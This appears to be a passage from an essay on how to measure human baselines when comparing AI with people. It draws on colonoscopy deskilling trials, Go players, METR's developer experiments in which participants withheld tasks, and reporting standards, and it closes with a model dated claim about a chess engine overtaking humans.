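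A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was almost the same as before AI.

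Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after people stop using the system. If so, a doctor's unaided performance depends on when they last worked with AI, and a baseline measured after one day without AI could differ from one measured after six months. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a moderate decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of almost a quarter in the odds of finding a growth.

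Go players and colonoscopy doctors use AI differently. Go professionals study with an engine at home but play tournaments without one. The Polish doctors had AI marking growths for them during colonoscopies, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on such help become less attentive without it. This difference could explain why unaided skill rose among Go players and apparently fell among the doctors, but no study has compared the two ways of using AI within the same profession.

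### When people won't work without AI

A baseline can also become hard to measure because people no longer want to do the work unaided. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem with software developers. Its first experiment, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

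More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder, but it thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

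This can distort the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. All ten take 44 hours with AI and 80 without, so AI saves 45% of the time. If the developer holds back the two tasks that would be painful without AI, the other eight take 40 hours either way, so AI appears to save nothing and the unaided developer looks much faster than they are.

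In the experiment, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data very weak evidence on the size of the effect and believes the true speed-up was probably larger.

METR is considering several remedies. It could run shorter experiments at higher pay, or give everyone the same tasks so that nobody can hold any back. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to join.

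Chess and Go avoid this problem because tournaments forbid engines during play. Players must compete unaided to win prize money, so every official game adds to the record of unaided human skill. Most professions have no such rule, and they may have no equivalent of the old game records to grade afterwards. A fixed baseline for them therefore has to be measured before AI becomes part of the job.

### Which baseline for which purpose

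Someone forecasting the speed of AI progress should use a fixed human baseline. If the baseline rises or falls because of the programs, the measurement mixes changes in human skill with improvements in the programs. Both ends of the range should come from the same period. If the top is the best player of 2005, the bottom shouldn't be a beginner who learned from an engine in 2025.

Predicting whether AI will displace workers requires a contemporaneous baseline, because an employer chooses between the people and programs available now, wherever those people learned their skills. The comparison should also include people working with AI, since a worker who still improves on the program's results is worth keeping even if the program is better alone. But a contemporaneous baseline can't show whether adopting AI has improved the service. Patients at the Polish centres would also want to know how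 the AI-assisted examinations compare with those their doctors did before 2022.

The post-AI baseline is the best of the three for estimating human potential, but it gives only a lower bound because someone may find a better way to teach.

The crossing date should normally use the fixed baseline, because people can know it at the time of the crossing and nothing players learn afterwards will change it. Researchers can add the post-AI date to show how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. That choice hardly matters if the two dates are close, as they are in chess, but giving a single date would be misleading if they are far apart.

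### What a dated claim should state

Reports on AI systems often leave out basic facts about the humans they used for comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks for AI systems that work with images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Without a stated time limit, a reader can't tell whether a program beat people who were working carefully or rushing.

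*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for much of the missing information. A report should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. It should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why a comparison was not appropriate or feasible.

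A claim that AI passed humans on a certain date needs a few more details:

- **When the humans were measured.** For a rating, this means the date of the list as well as the date of the player's peak.
- **What they had trained with.** It should be clear whether they had access to AI, how strong it was and whether they had used it recently.
- **Which baseline the date uses.** A fixed baseline also needs its cut-off year.

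It would also help if developers archived the exact version of the program, with its hardware and time limits, so that later players could test directly whether they had overtaken it. Today's players can't do this with Deep Blue or AlphaGo.

For chess, a complete claim might read: "In 2006 Rybka 1.2, rated 2902 on the Swedish list, passed the highest rating any human had reached by then, Kasparov's 2851 on FIDE's list from 1999. The two lists may not share a scale. Kasparov had trained with PC engines weaker than himself. The crossing year is the same if the baseline is Carlsen's 2882 from May 2014, which he reached after years of training with superhuman engines."
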